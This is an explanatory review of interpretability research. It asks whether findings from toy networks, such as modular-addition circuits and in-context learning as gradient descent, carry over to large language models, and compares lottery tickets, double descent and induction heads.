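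Llama's mistakes already gave some reason to doubt that it calculates on a circle, where passing from December to January is no harder than any other step. Llama got every month question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% right when the answer went past December. For hours, accuracy fell from 100% to 60.6% when the answer went past midnight. Llama also did poorly when asked explicitly to add modulo 7, 12 and 24.

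The team first located the calculation by using an optimization method to find, for each type of question, a small set of directions in the model's internal values that carried the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. For months, eight directions were enough. The team checked these directions by copying the values along them from one question to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

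Just before the neurons of layer 18, copying worked for both the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after them, copying the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but copying the answer now worked. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so the model appeared to combine its two inputs at layer 18 in all four tasks. Yet the team could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays at layer 18 in the last position, where the calculation takes place. The circle appeared there only in layers 22 to 25.

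In the decisive test, the team copied values between different tasks. If Llama finds the month by ordinary addition, its values for 6 + 8 and for "six months after August" should be interchangeable, because August is the eighth month. The team tested this in both directions:

- **From sums to months:** copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, the month that corresponds to 14. For sums up to 24, this kind of prediction was right about as often as Llama normally answers such questions correctly.
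- **From months to sums:** copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. Over 60% of such copies gave the predicted number, if answers that were exactly 100 too high also count.

A circuit that worked modulo 12 would already have reduced 14 to 2, and it would give the same result for sums of 3 and 15, since both lead to March. Llama's values for these two sums produced different numbers in the addition prompt and never made the model more likely to name a month.

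When Llama answered month questions incorrectly, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. For example, twenty months after October is June, and the intermediate sum is 30. When the team copied Llama's internal values from incorrectly answered month questions into an addition prompt, the correct sum appeared in 63% of the interventions. This failure to convert explains why Llama struggles when the answer goes past December, since a sum of 12 or less already matches the number of a month.

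### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Most of that smaller loss was on sums of two large numbers, so the team thinks it missed some neurons with long periods. The neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were all among the 28, apart from one for hours.

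The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The contributions of the neurons in each group add up to the correct angle on that group's circle. In 6 + 8, for example, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288° on the circle with period 10. Adding these angles and subtracting a full turn gives 144°, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. The circle with period 20 distinguishes 14 from 4.

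On each of these circles, Llama therefore does a modular addition much like the toy network's. Each of its neurons also computes two quantities from the model's internal values and multiplies them. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends on the starting month, weekday or hour and the other on the number to add. The Clock algorithm needs this kind of multiplication, which the toy network gets from attention. For ordinary sums, however, both quantities in every neuron depend on both numbers, so the match with the Clock algorithm is incomplete.

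The team also located the Fourier features using only ordinary sums, then changed them directly in the other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the stored sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June, and such changes generally shifted the answers as predicted. But the team had to make the features ten times as strong as normal, which it takes as a sign that the features may not fully control the later layers.

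For weekday questions, Llama's sums were four too high, as if Monday were day 5, and the team could not explain how the model numbers the days. The team did not study questions that count backwards or ask for the distance between two months, and it did not work out how the model converts a sum of 14 into February. All the results come from one model, so another might handle months differently.

### Where the periodic features come from

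Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Convergent Evolution* that Llama's circles have periods of 2, 5 and 10 because of how people write numbers. They found waves with these periods in the number vectors of every language model they examined, including models that are not transformers. They also found the waves in older word vectors, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

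A wave does not guarantee that a model can use the corresponding remainder. Suppose a model stores each number as a single value, Ar + Bm, where r is the last digit and m is the number of tens. The strength of the wave with period 10 depends only on A. But if B is large, numbers with the same last digit are scattered among the others, and a simple classifier cannot pick them out.

Fu and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to read remainders from the number vectors, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect results score 100. In a transformer with 300 million parameters, the classifier scored 96 for telling odd numbers from even ones and 85 for identifying the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger waves after training on the same text, but the classifier did no better than chance on its number vectors.

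They then changed the transformer's training text to find out what makes the remainders readable. The waves remained in every version.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 85.4 |
| at most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| split into stretches of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| at most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| split into stretches of two tokens | 40.6 |
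| numbers exchanged for those from another sequence | 28.8 |
| numbers redrawn at random, keeping their overall frequency | about 0 |

The transformer learned usable remainders gradually during pretraining, without the sudden change seen in grokking. It learned them from the words around numbers and from other numbers nearby. Accuracy on remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed close to chance, so ordinary text does little to teach a model the period of 7 that weekday arithmetic would need.

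Fu and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from waves alone. The warning is sound, but the Nanda and Zhou studies also found that accuracy fell when they removed waves, which could not be explained by the waves merely being present.

Training on sums alone can also produce circles, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If each token holds three digits, a model that adds nine-digit numbers must compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, including any carry. Networks trained on this task developed nearly perfect features for 2, 5 and 10. When the sums were below 1,000, so that every number fitted into one token and nothing wrapped around, the features varied between runs and the remainders stayed unreadable. This probably explains why Zhou and colleagues found no fast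 waves in models trained from scratch, since their sums also fitted into single tokens.

The number base determines the periods of the features. Networks trained on six-digit sums in base 15 developed features with periods 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 developed no usable remainder features. Both 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5) are products of coprime factors greater than 1, but 16 is not. This fits the Chinese Remainder Theorem account of the toy networks, in which they also split modular addition into several smaller problems.

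### Shared parts in a different procedure

The toy analysis correctly suggested several parts of how large models add, but not how Llama puts them together.

| Part of the toy circuit | Counterpart in large models |
|---|---|
| numbers on circles | yes, with periods that suit base 10 |
| several periods that together identify the answer | yes, in GPT-2-XL and Llama |
| addition of angles on each circle | yes in Llama, though not exactly as in the Clock algorithm; suspected in GPT-J |
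| one-step addition in the task's own modulus | no, for months, weekdays and hours in Llama |

The toy network had only one task, so a circuit specific to the modulus 113 was enough. Ordinary sums are far more common in a language model's training data than questions about the month after next, and a general method of addition can handle both. Studying a network trained only on modular addition could not have revealed this reuse.

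The evidence for the shared parts also comes from a much wider range of models than the evidence about the whole procedure. Fu and colleagues could read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with up to 671 billion parameters. Feucht and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is poor at explicit modular arithmetic. A model that does such arithmetic well may have a circuit for it that Llama lacks, or it may convert ordinary sums more reliably. Copying that model's values for 3 and 15 months into an addition prompt would help distinguish these possibilities.

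## Does in-context learning in large models work as small regression models suggested?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists a few countries with their capitals and ends with "Germany", the model will continue with "Berlin". In 2022 and 2023, researchers reported that small transformers trained on regression problems learn from their prompts by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. The evidence is good for the simplest networks, but nobody has found the same mechanism in a pretrained language model, and tests on ordinary language tasks mostly count against it.

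### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

The toy task comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each prompt contains pairs of an input x and an output y, followed by a new x whose y the network has to predict. A linear rule, different for each prompt, turns x into y. With 20-dimensional inputs, a trained transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule, makes no error once it has 20 examples. The transformer did about as well after training on only 10,000 rules, even though the best of those would have given an error of around 0.5 on a new prompt. It therefore could not have relied on memorized rules and must have learned some procedure for working out new ones.

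von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that this procedure is gradient descent, which lowers a loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small way in the direction that reduces it fastest. For a linear rule y = Wx and N examples, the loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and one step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate.

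Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the rule is to double x. If W starts at 0 and η = 0.2, the errors are −2 and −4, and ΔW = −0.1 × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = 1. After one step, the prediction for x = 3 is 3. A second step raises W to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and further steps bring it closer to the right answer, 6.

An attention layer can reach the same prediction without storing W anywhere. It multiplies the new x by each example's x and y, then adds up the products. Here the sum is 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30, and multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives 3. The layer can also compute a prediction for each example in the same way and subtract it from that example's y, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer working on these remainders adds 1.5 to the prediction, as a second step of gradient descent would.

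von Oswald and colleagues wrote down a set of weights that makes a layer do this. They departed from the standard transformer in one respect, leaving out the softmax step in attention. This simplified version is called linear self-attention.

They then trained a single layer of this kind from random weights, on a stream of new regression problems with ten examples each. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and small changes to the new x affected both predictions in almost the same way. Two different algorithms might agree this closely, so the team also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-set ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. The layer also matched gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training, where both did worse.

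The match with gradient descent became looser as the networks became more realistic. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. The team could describe them with a variant of gradient descent it named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every layer, but for a five-layer network this meant tuning ten numbers. A critic objected that so many adjustable numbers make a good fit easier to find. With softmax, a layer with one attention head could not match gradient descent at all, and a layer with two heads only came close.

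### How the result became a claim about language models

von Oswald and colleagues stated their hypothesis for transformers trained on "auto-regressive tasks" in general, which include predicting the next word. They also wrote that they expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", and that there might be many other methods of in-context learning. Damai Dai and others went further the same year in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, whose subtitle announced that language models "secretly perform gradient descent as meta-optimizers".

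The idea interested AI safety researchers because it seemed to provide a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. Until then they had discussed such models mostly in theory. The idea would also have explained a poorly understood ability in terms of one of the best-understood algorithms in the field.

The inference from the regression networks to language models skips several steps.

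| | Regression networks | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | prompts of the same kind as the test | ordinary text |
| Attention | without softmax in the closest match | with softmax |
| Weights that perform gradient descent | built by hand, then found by training in a single layer | never identified |
| Input | continuous numbers, with each x and its y in one token | words, with questions and answers spread over many tokens |

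von Oswald and colleagues dealt with part of the last difference. When they put x and y into separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to merge neighbouring tokens in its first layer and then matched one step of gradient descent. It needed softmax in the first layer and about ten times as much training.

The difference in training data is harder to overcome. The toy networks trained only on regression problems, and even then the single layer failed to match gradient descent when it trained on just 128 problems. Developers do not train language models to learn from examples this way, and the models acquire the ability by learning to predict text.

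Language prompts also differ from the regression task in what the examples provide. In the regression task, the examples contain all the information about the rule. A model that completes "Germany" with "Berlin" learned that fact in training, and the examples only indicate that the task is to name capitals. To answer a question about capitals by gradient descent, a model would first have to turn it into a regression problem, and the toy work does not explain how.

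### Gradient descent compared with prompting in LLaMA

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the toy work shows only that some transformer weights can perform gradient descent on a given task. It doesn't follow that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Besides the difference in training data, they raise three objections to the hand-built weights:

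- **Zeros:** in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.
- **Number of examples:** the construction multiplies by η/N, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples in the prompt. With no examples, this factor becomes infinite.
- **Changes during training:** GPT-J's ability to classify news from examples stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing.

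The objection about the number of examples is the strongest. The other two are weaker because they assume that a real model would have to contain the hand-built matrices. As von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of these matrices matter, so very different matrices can do the same calculation. If a model mixed x and y in its internal values, the equivalent matrices might contain no zeros.

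Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning is more sensitive than gradient descent to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order makes no difference. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied much more than when they trained it on those examples, even with training methods that are somewhat sensitive to order. The result rules out an exact equivalence with the toy algorithm but not an approximate one, since a language model processes each example in its prompt using only the text up to that point.

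Their main experiment compared prompting with actual gradient descent on four text classification datasets. They put up to eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 epochs and tested it without them in the prompt. In some runs they updated the whole model. In others they updated only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, because earlier work suggested that a small implicit model might be there.

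They compared prompting and fine-tuning on accuracy, on how many of the ten most likely next tokens were the same, and on how similar the probabilities of those shared tokens were. The two differed clearly on all three. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order gave results much closer to each other than to those of the fine-tuned model. Prompting was also generally more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36% and 49% on the four datasets, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%.

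The accuracy gap is better evidence than the comparison of likely tokens. When Shen and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that differed in learning rate and length of training, most pairs also had few likely tokens in common. Two models can therefore differ on this measure even if both were trained by gradient descent.

The experiment is also a better test of the claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* than of the original hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the model fits a much smaller model within its internal values, not that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model's own weights. Shen and colleagues tried only a few candidates for this smaller model, because testing every possible subset of weights was not feasible. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

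Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, had already found a problem with the positive evidence from language models. Researchers had measured how similar the effects of prompting and fine-tuning were, but untrained models, which cannot learn from examples, got comparable similarity scores. Deutch and colleagues also noted that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas ordinary gradients also depend on later ones. A version of gradient descent whose updates don't depend on later layers resembled prompting significantly more.

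### A direct test of the regression claim

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, compared a linear model with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They made up 500 pairings, each linking a dataset's category names to random words. They showed LLaMA 32 examples of a pairing and then asked about a word that had already appeared among them. They used gradient descent to fit the linear model to LLaMA's own word vectors, with 80 passes over the examples, one for each of LLaMA's layers.

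On the dataset with the most categories, the linear rule scored 99.9 out of 100 on average, while LLaMA scored 59.8. If LLaMA had been running the linear rule, it should have done well on this task. Li, Hou and colleagues also report that the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, but this adds little, because the linear rule's scores were almost all perfect and so hardly varied.

In another experiment, they changed either the labels or the texts in ordinary classification tasks. When they replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words, LLaMA still scored above 80 on average with enough examples. When they instead replaced the words in the texts according to a fixed scheme, it scored at or below chance, however many examples it saw. A simple classifier trained on the same altered texts scored around 50, compared with 41 for guessing.

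A general learning algorithm shouldn't depend this much on whether the words make sense, so LLaMA was clearly using what it had learned in pretraining. But it could still have been using some form of gradient descent. In their work on toy networks, von Oswald and colleagues also considered networks that first compute useful features of the input and then fit a linear rule to those features. Such a network would fail too, because scrambling the words would spoil the features.

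Li, Hou and colleagues think that language models learn in context by combining tasks they already know. On the dataset with the most categories, LLaMA scored 95.8 when each word was paired with a synonym and 59.8 when the pairings were random. Induction heads are another rival explanation for in-context learning.

### Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

Some researchers defend a weaker equivalence. *Learning without training* (2025) showed that in one simple type of transformer block, a prompt has exactly the same effect as a particular change to the block's weights. If the prompt changes a layer's input from 2 to 3, for example, multiplying the layer's weight by 1.5 would have done the same. For an input vector that the prompt changes from z to z′, the required change to a weight matrix W is

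ΔW = W(z′ − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended this to current language model designs. The researchers removed the prompt from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and changed its weights according to their formulas. The model then produced the same tokens as it had with the prompt. In the less precise arithmetic that developers commonly use, 87.5% of the tokens matched at first, and all of them matched after the researchers rearranged the calculation.

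This equivalence is exact and applies to real models, but we can infer little from it about how they learn. The weight changes must be recalculated for every new token, and calculating them requires first running the model with the prompt. Infinitely many other changes would have the same effect. Goldwaser and colleagues also show that their changes can be written as steps of gradient descent on a specially constructed loss, but they acknowledge that none of this implies that the transformer "explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

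### Other algorithms in the toy networks

Another defence of the internal optimizer idea is that the model uses a better method than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers trained on regression prompts learn a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. This could explain why the deeper networks of von Oswald and colleagues did better than plain gradient descent. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two accounts may describe similar calculations.

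The toy networks might also calculate the answer directly. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that computes the least-squares formula in one go. Its experiments suggest that different training runs can reach different solutions, as they do in modular addition. The paper calls the experimental evidence for gradient descent in trained networks "still unclear". A follow-up from November, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), notes that even a transformer trained on this simple task is "not fully explained".

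It is also doubtful that larger toy networks learn a general algorithm. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, then tested it on targets of a different size while keeping the coefficients similar to those in training. Targets ten times as large increased the network's mean squared error by a factor of 100 million, but would increase that of gradient descent starting from zero by a factor of only 100. So this network had learned a method that worked only on problems like those in its training, unlike the single linear layer, which still matched gradient descent on unfamiliar inputs.

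### Hidden Markov models in pretrained models

The most favourable evidence from pretrained models concerns sequences of abstract symbols. A hidden Markov model produces such a sequence from a hidden state, which changes at random with fixed probabilities and determines how likely each symbol is. A language model has no useful knowledge about a newly invented process of this kind, so it has to learn the probabilities from the prompt, as the regression networks did.

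*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on such sequences. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer. The team also compared the language models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single algorithm matched the language models on all 75.

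Dai, Gao and colleagues then examined Qwen-3-1.7B by activation patching. They changed the model's internal values to fit what a candidate algorithm would predict for a different sequence, and checked whether the model's prediction changed accordingly. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, patches based on an algorithm that uses only the latest symbol had almost no effect. The most effective patches came from an algorithm that predicts the next symbol from a weighted combination of the last four. When the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, both kinds of patch worked well. They conclude that language models learn "gradient-descent-like approximations" that look back over a limited stretch of text.

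The patches are good evidence about which symbols the model uses, but much weaker evidence that it uses gradient descent, because they changed the algorithm's predictions and not the process that fits its weights. The team tested versions of this algorithm that fit the weights by gradient descent and one that uses ridge regression, which can calculate them directly. Both methods can produce the same kind of prediction.

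The team could also read an estimate of the fitted weights from Qwen's internal values, but this alone does not show that Qwen uses the estimate. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the team could accurately read off the probabilities of the hidden states, yet patching did not change the model's predictions as expected.

### A failed, untested or misread result

The claim that pretrained transformers learn every task from their prompts by gradient descent does not hold. It cannot explain why the order of the examples matters so much, or why LLaMA 2 did poorly on word pairings that a linear rule learned almost perfectly.

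Language models may run something like gradient descent when a prompt contains a numerical or statistical pattern that their existing knowledge does not cover, but this narrower claim is still largely untested. Most tests have used text classification, where a model can do well by recognizing the task. The experiments with hidden Markov models used more suitable prompts but did not isolate the learning steps.

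The toy result was also misread, partly because of how von Oswald and colleagues presented it. Their strongest evidence was for a single layer without softmax, but their title and hypothesis referred to transformers in general. Researchers had a well-tested circuit for modular addition before they looked for its parts in large models, but for in-context learning they began the search while they still disagreed about the algorithm in all but the simplest toy networks.

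Researchers could test the narrower claim by giving a pretrained model a regression problem and looking for its estimate of the rule at each layer. They could then change the estimate halfway through the model. If the later layers perform gradient descent, they should reduce the new error by the amount the update formula predicts. A model that calculates the answer directly would have no intermediate estimate to correct.

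## How typical are the failures?

Grokking, the modular-addition circuit and gradient descent in context have so far been less successful in large models than researchers hoped. But people making decisions about research effort need a success rate, and three well-known disappointments are not enough to estimate one. Lottery tickets, double descent and induction heads are three more cases, and one of them is a clear success. The small networks in these additional cases often learned from real images or text, so they are looser examples of toy models than a network that only adds numbers.

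### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often remove, or prune, 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate. If they give the pruned network new random weights and train it from the beginning, however, it learns more slowly and ends up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
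2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Set every remaining weight back to its saved starting value.
5. Train the smaller network.

They usually repeated the cycle, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time, so that ten rounds left about 11% of the network.

Frankle and Carbin's smallest network, LeNet, had 266,000 weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and its accuracy fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% were left. The starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections. When Frankle and Carbin kept the pattern at 21% but drew new random values, the network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation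 loss as it did with the original values. Three small classifiers trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 gained more accuracy than LeNet, 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points at best.

Frankle and Carbin proposed that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone for no more steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its initial weights were a lucky random draw. If engineers could find the ticket before training, they could train only the small network and save most of the computation.

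The procedure first failed in the same paper, on two deeper image classifiers trained at the usual learning rate of 0.1. The pruned networks did no better than ones with new random weights. Frankle and Carbin restored the effect by lowering the learning rate or adding a warm-up, but for one of the two classifiers they found no setting that worked at the original rate. They did not try ImageNet, a much larger image collection, because the procedure requires training a network 15 or more times in a row.

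In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) confirmed the failure on larger tasks. They fixed it by resetting the remaining weights to their values from an early training step instead of their starting values.

| Network | Images | Accuracy lost when weights went back to the start | Approximate rewinding point that removed the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
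| LeNet | handwritten digits | 0.1 points | none needed |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 0.8% of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% of training |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 5.5% of training |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 3.5% of training |

The number of weights does not explain the failure. The original procedure failed on ResNet-20, which has about 274,000 weights, only slightly more than LeNet, but it worked on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 4.3 million.

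Frankle and colleagues traced the difference to how sensitive training was to chance. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights, changing only the order of the images and the random alterations applied to them. They then mixed the two final sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

A network counted as stable if mixing two trained copies of it gave an error within two percentage points of the copies' average, meaning that both copies had ended in the same region of good solutions. LeNet was stable from the start. For the larger networks, mixing two copies made at the start of training produced an error close to random guessing, but the networks were stable when the copies were made slightly later. At the most extreme levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable. The lower learning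 rates and warm-ups that Frankle and Carbin had found by trial and error also made the subnetworks stable, which supports the explanation that instability causes subnetworks to fail.

Rewinding weakened the original claim. The rewound weights are no longer random, so Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks winning tickets and called them "matching" instead. Their earlier *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) restated the hypothesis to say that a suitable subnetwork exists at some early training step k, with the original hypothesis as the special case k = 0. Engineers would have to train the full network to step k, and they would still need a complete training run to discover which weights to keep.

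Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, later showed that large networks can go all the way back to their starting weights if the training method is stable enough. This supports the original claim as worded, but not the hope of avoiding training the full network. Their experiments suggested that the tickets return to the region of solutions that the full network had already found. They concluded that the procedure could not have found existing tickets without first training the full network.

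Rewinding was useful for compressing networks after training, where it matched or outperformed standard methods of the time. But Frankle, interviewed by Scallan (2026) in *Embracing empiricism*, reported generally telling people who write about efficient ways to find tickets to "find something more relevant to work on". Frankle said the method had seen limited use because finding the small network still requires training the large one, and because current hardware works best on full blocks of numbers, so removing scattered ones saves little time. Frankle thought the work's lasting contribution was to help make purely experimental research respectable in computer science. That contribution, like the persuasive value Nanda saw in the modular-addition work, did not depend on the effect carrying over to larger models.

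### Double descent

Statisticians traditionally expect test error to fall and then rise as a model grows, because a larger model first captures more of the real pattern, then begins to fit noise in its training data. In double descent, the error falls again as the model grows further. Belkin and colleagues named the effect in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), but *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces similar observations back to 1995. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a linear model and an image classifier, so the effect is not unique to deep learning.

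Test error peaks at the size where a model can only just fit its training set. Such a model has almost no choice of solutions, and fitting every example, including the mistaken ones, may force it to take extreme values elsewhere. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find one with small weights. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that, when fitted by gradient descent, passes through all the training points and still follows the true curve closely.

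Linear regression shows how sharp the peak can be. Suppose there are n training examples and d independent, normally distributed inputs, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If training picks the smallest weights that fit best, the noise adds the following amount to the average squared error on new examples:

σ²d / (n − d − 1) if d < n − 1

σ²n / (d − n − 1) if d > n + 1

With 100 examples, this part of the error is about 1σ² for 50 inputs, 10σ² for 90 and 98σ² for 98. It then falls to 11σ² for 110 inputs, 1σ² for 200 and 0.1σ² for 1,000. The formula also shows how extra data can hurt, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. With 110 inputs, going from 55 examples to 100 moves the model toward the peak and raises this part of the error from 1σ² to 11σ².

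This term is zero when the labels contain no noise, which is why noisy labels matter so much in the experiments. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that adding wrong labels made the peak higher and moved it toward larger models, presumably because memorizing wrong labels takes more capacity. It also notes that the peak does not always appear.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found double descent in a range of modern networks. They also found that test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Deep double descent*, the networks showed the effect when trained without early stopping or regularization. Regularization methods, such as weight decay, discourage the extreme solutions that produce the peak in test error, so a well-regularized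 model may improve steadily with size instead.

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that double descent generally does not appear in published scaling curves for language models, and suggest regularization as a possible reason. The amount of data is probably another. A model trained on hundreds of tokens per weight, most of them seen only once, cannot come close to fitting its whole training set, so the peak in test error would lie at model sizes far beyond those on the curves.

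If so, the effect should reappear when a model sees part of its training text often enough to memorize it. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) deliberately created this situation in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text was new, and the rest came from a small subset that the model saw many times.

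When repeated text made up 10% of training, a model with 800 million parameters did worst if the repeated subset was 0.1% of the total and appeared about 100 times. It then performed like a model half its size. Repeating text a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny subset very many times. The damage peaked where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, as double descent theory would suggest. When repeats made up 90% of training, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again. At 50%, the test loss had a long plateau instead of a rise.

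Double descent therefore has a counterpart in language models, under conditions that most pretraining avoids. Those conditions can still arise in practice, because developers deliberately repeat their best text and sometimes miss duplicates. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that even two passes over some text could noticeably harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters if it trained on only 100 billion tokens. They expected less harm in practice because large models train for longer. Chai and Xiong later found that a second pass helps nearly as much as fresh text, which also suggests that mild repetition is fairly safe, at least in the models they tested.

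Repeated data hurt performance on some tests much more than on others. With 3% repeated data, models lost at most 15% of their effective size on ordinary text. On a test that repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times, they did as badly as models with as few as a third of the parameters. Hernandez and colleagues connected this to induction heads, whose characteristic attention pattern also weakened more than overall performance did.

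### Induction heads

If a text has already mentioned "Neel Nanda" and the word "Neel" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Nanda" and raises its score as the next word. This requires two attention heads in different layers. At every position, the earlier head copies information from the previous token, so the position of "Nanda" then includes the information that "Neel" preceded it. The later head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. In the usual design, a single attention layer cannot do this, because it compares each position with the current one separately, without information about which positions are neighbours.

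A team at Anthropic found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and none of the usual layers of neurons. Nanda, a member of that team, said in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that a second paper found them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. He had also seen them in DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, and called the result "one of the best vindications thus far" of work on tiny models.

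The second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), claimed that induction heads exist in models of many sizes and that they may account for most in-context learning. The team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than early ones. The evidence for the second claim depends on the size of the model.

| Evidence that the heads drive in-context learning | Small models | Large models |
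|---|---|---|
| In-context learning improves sharply when the heads form | yes | yes |
| Changing the architecture so the heads form more easily brings the improvement forward | yes | not tested |
| Switching the heads off weakens in-context learning | yes | not tested |
| Heads that copy exact sequences also handle looser matches, such as translations | not the main evidence | yes, in selected examples |

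The middle two rows describe interventions, so the evidence for small models is causal. The evidence for large models was correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible for the improvement. Olsson and colleagues argued against this partly by citing the resemblance between small and large models. They also suggested that induction heads explain the older puzzle of why one-layer transformers follow different scaling laws from deeper ones. This is plausible because one-layer models cannot form the circuit, but they differ from deeper models in other ways too.

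Research from 2025 has weakened the broader claim. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. By disabling each kind in 12 language models, they found that learning from examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these had been induction heads earlier in training. Feucht and others found another type, which copies whole words or concepts. When they disabled the ordinary induction heads, models tended to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

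Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of in-context learning. It can mean predicting late tokens better than early ones, which copying names and phrases helps with, or working out a task from a few examples, which often requires more than copying. The finding that large models contain induction heads and use them to copy has held up much better than the claim that these heads explain in-context learning as a whole.

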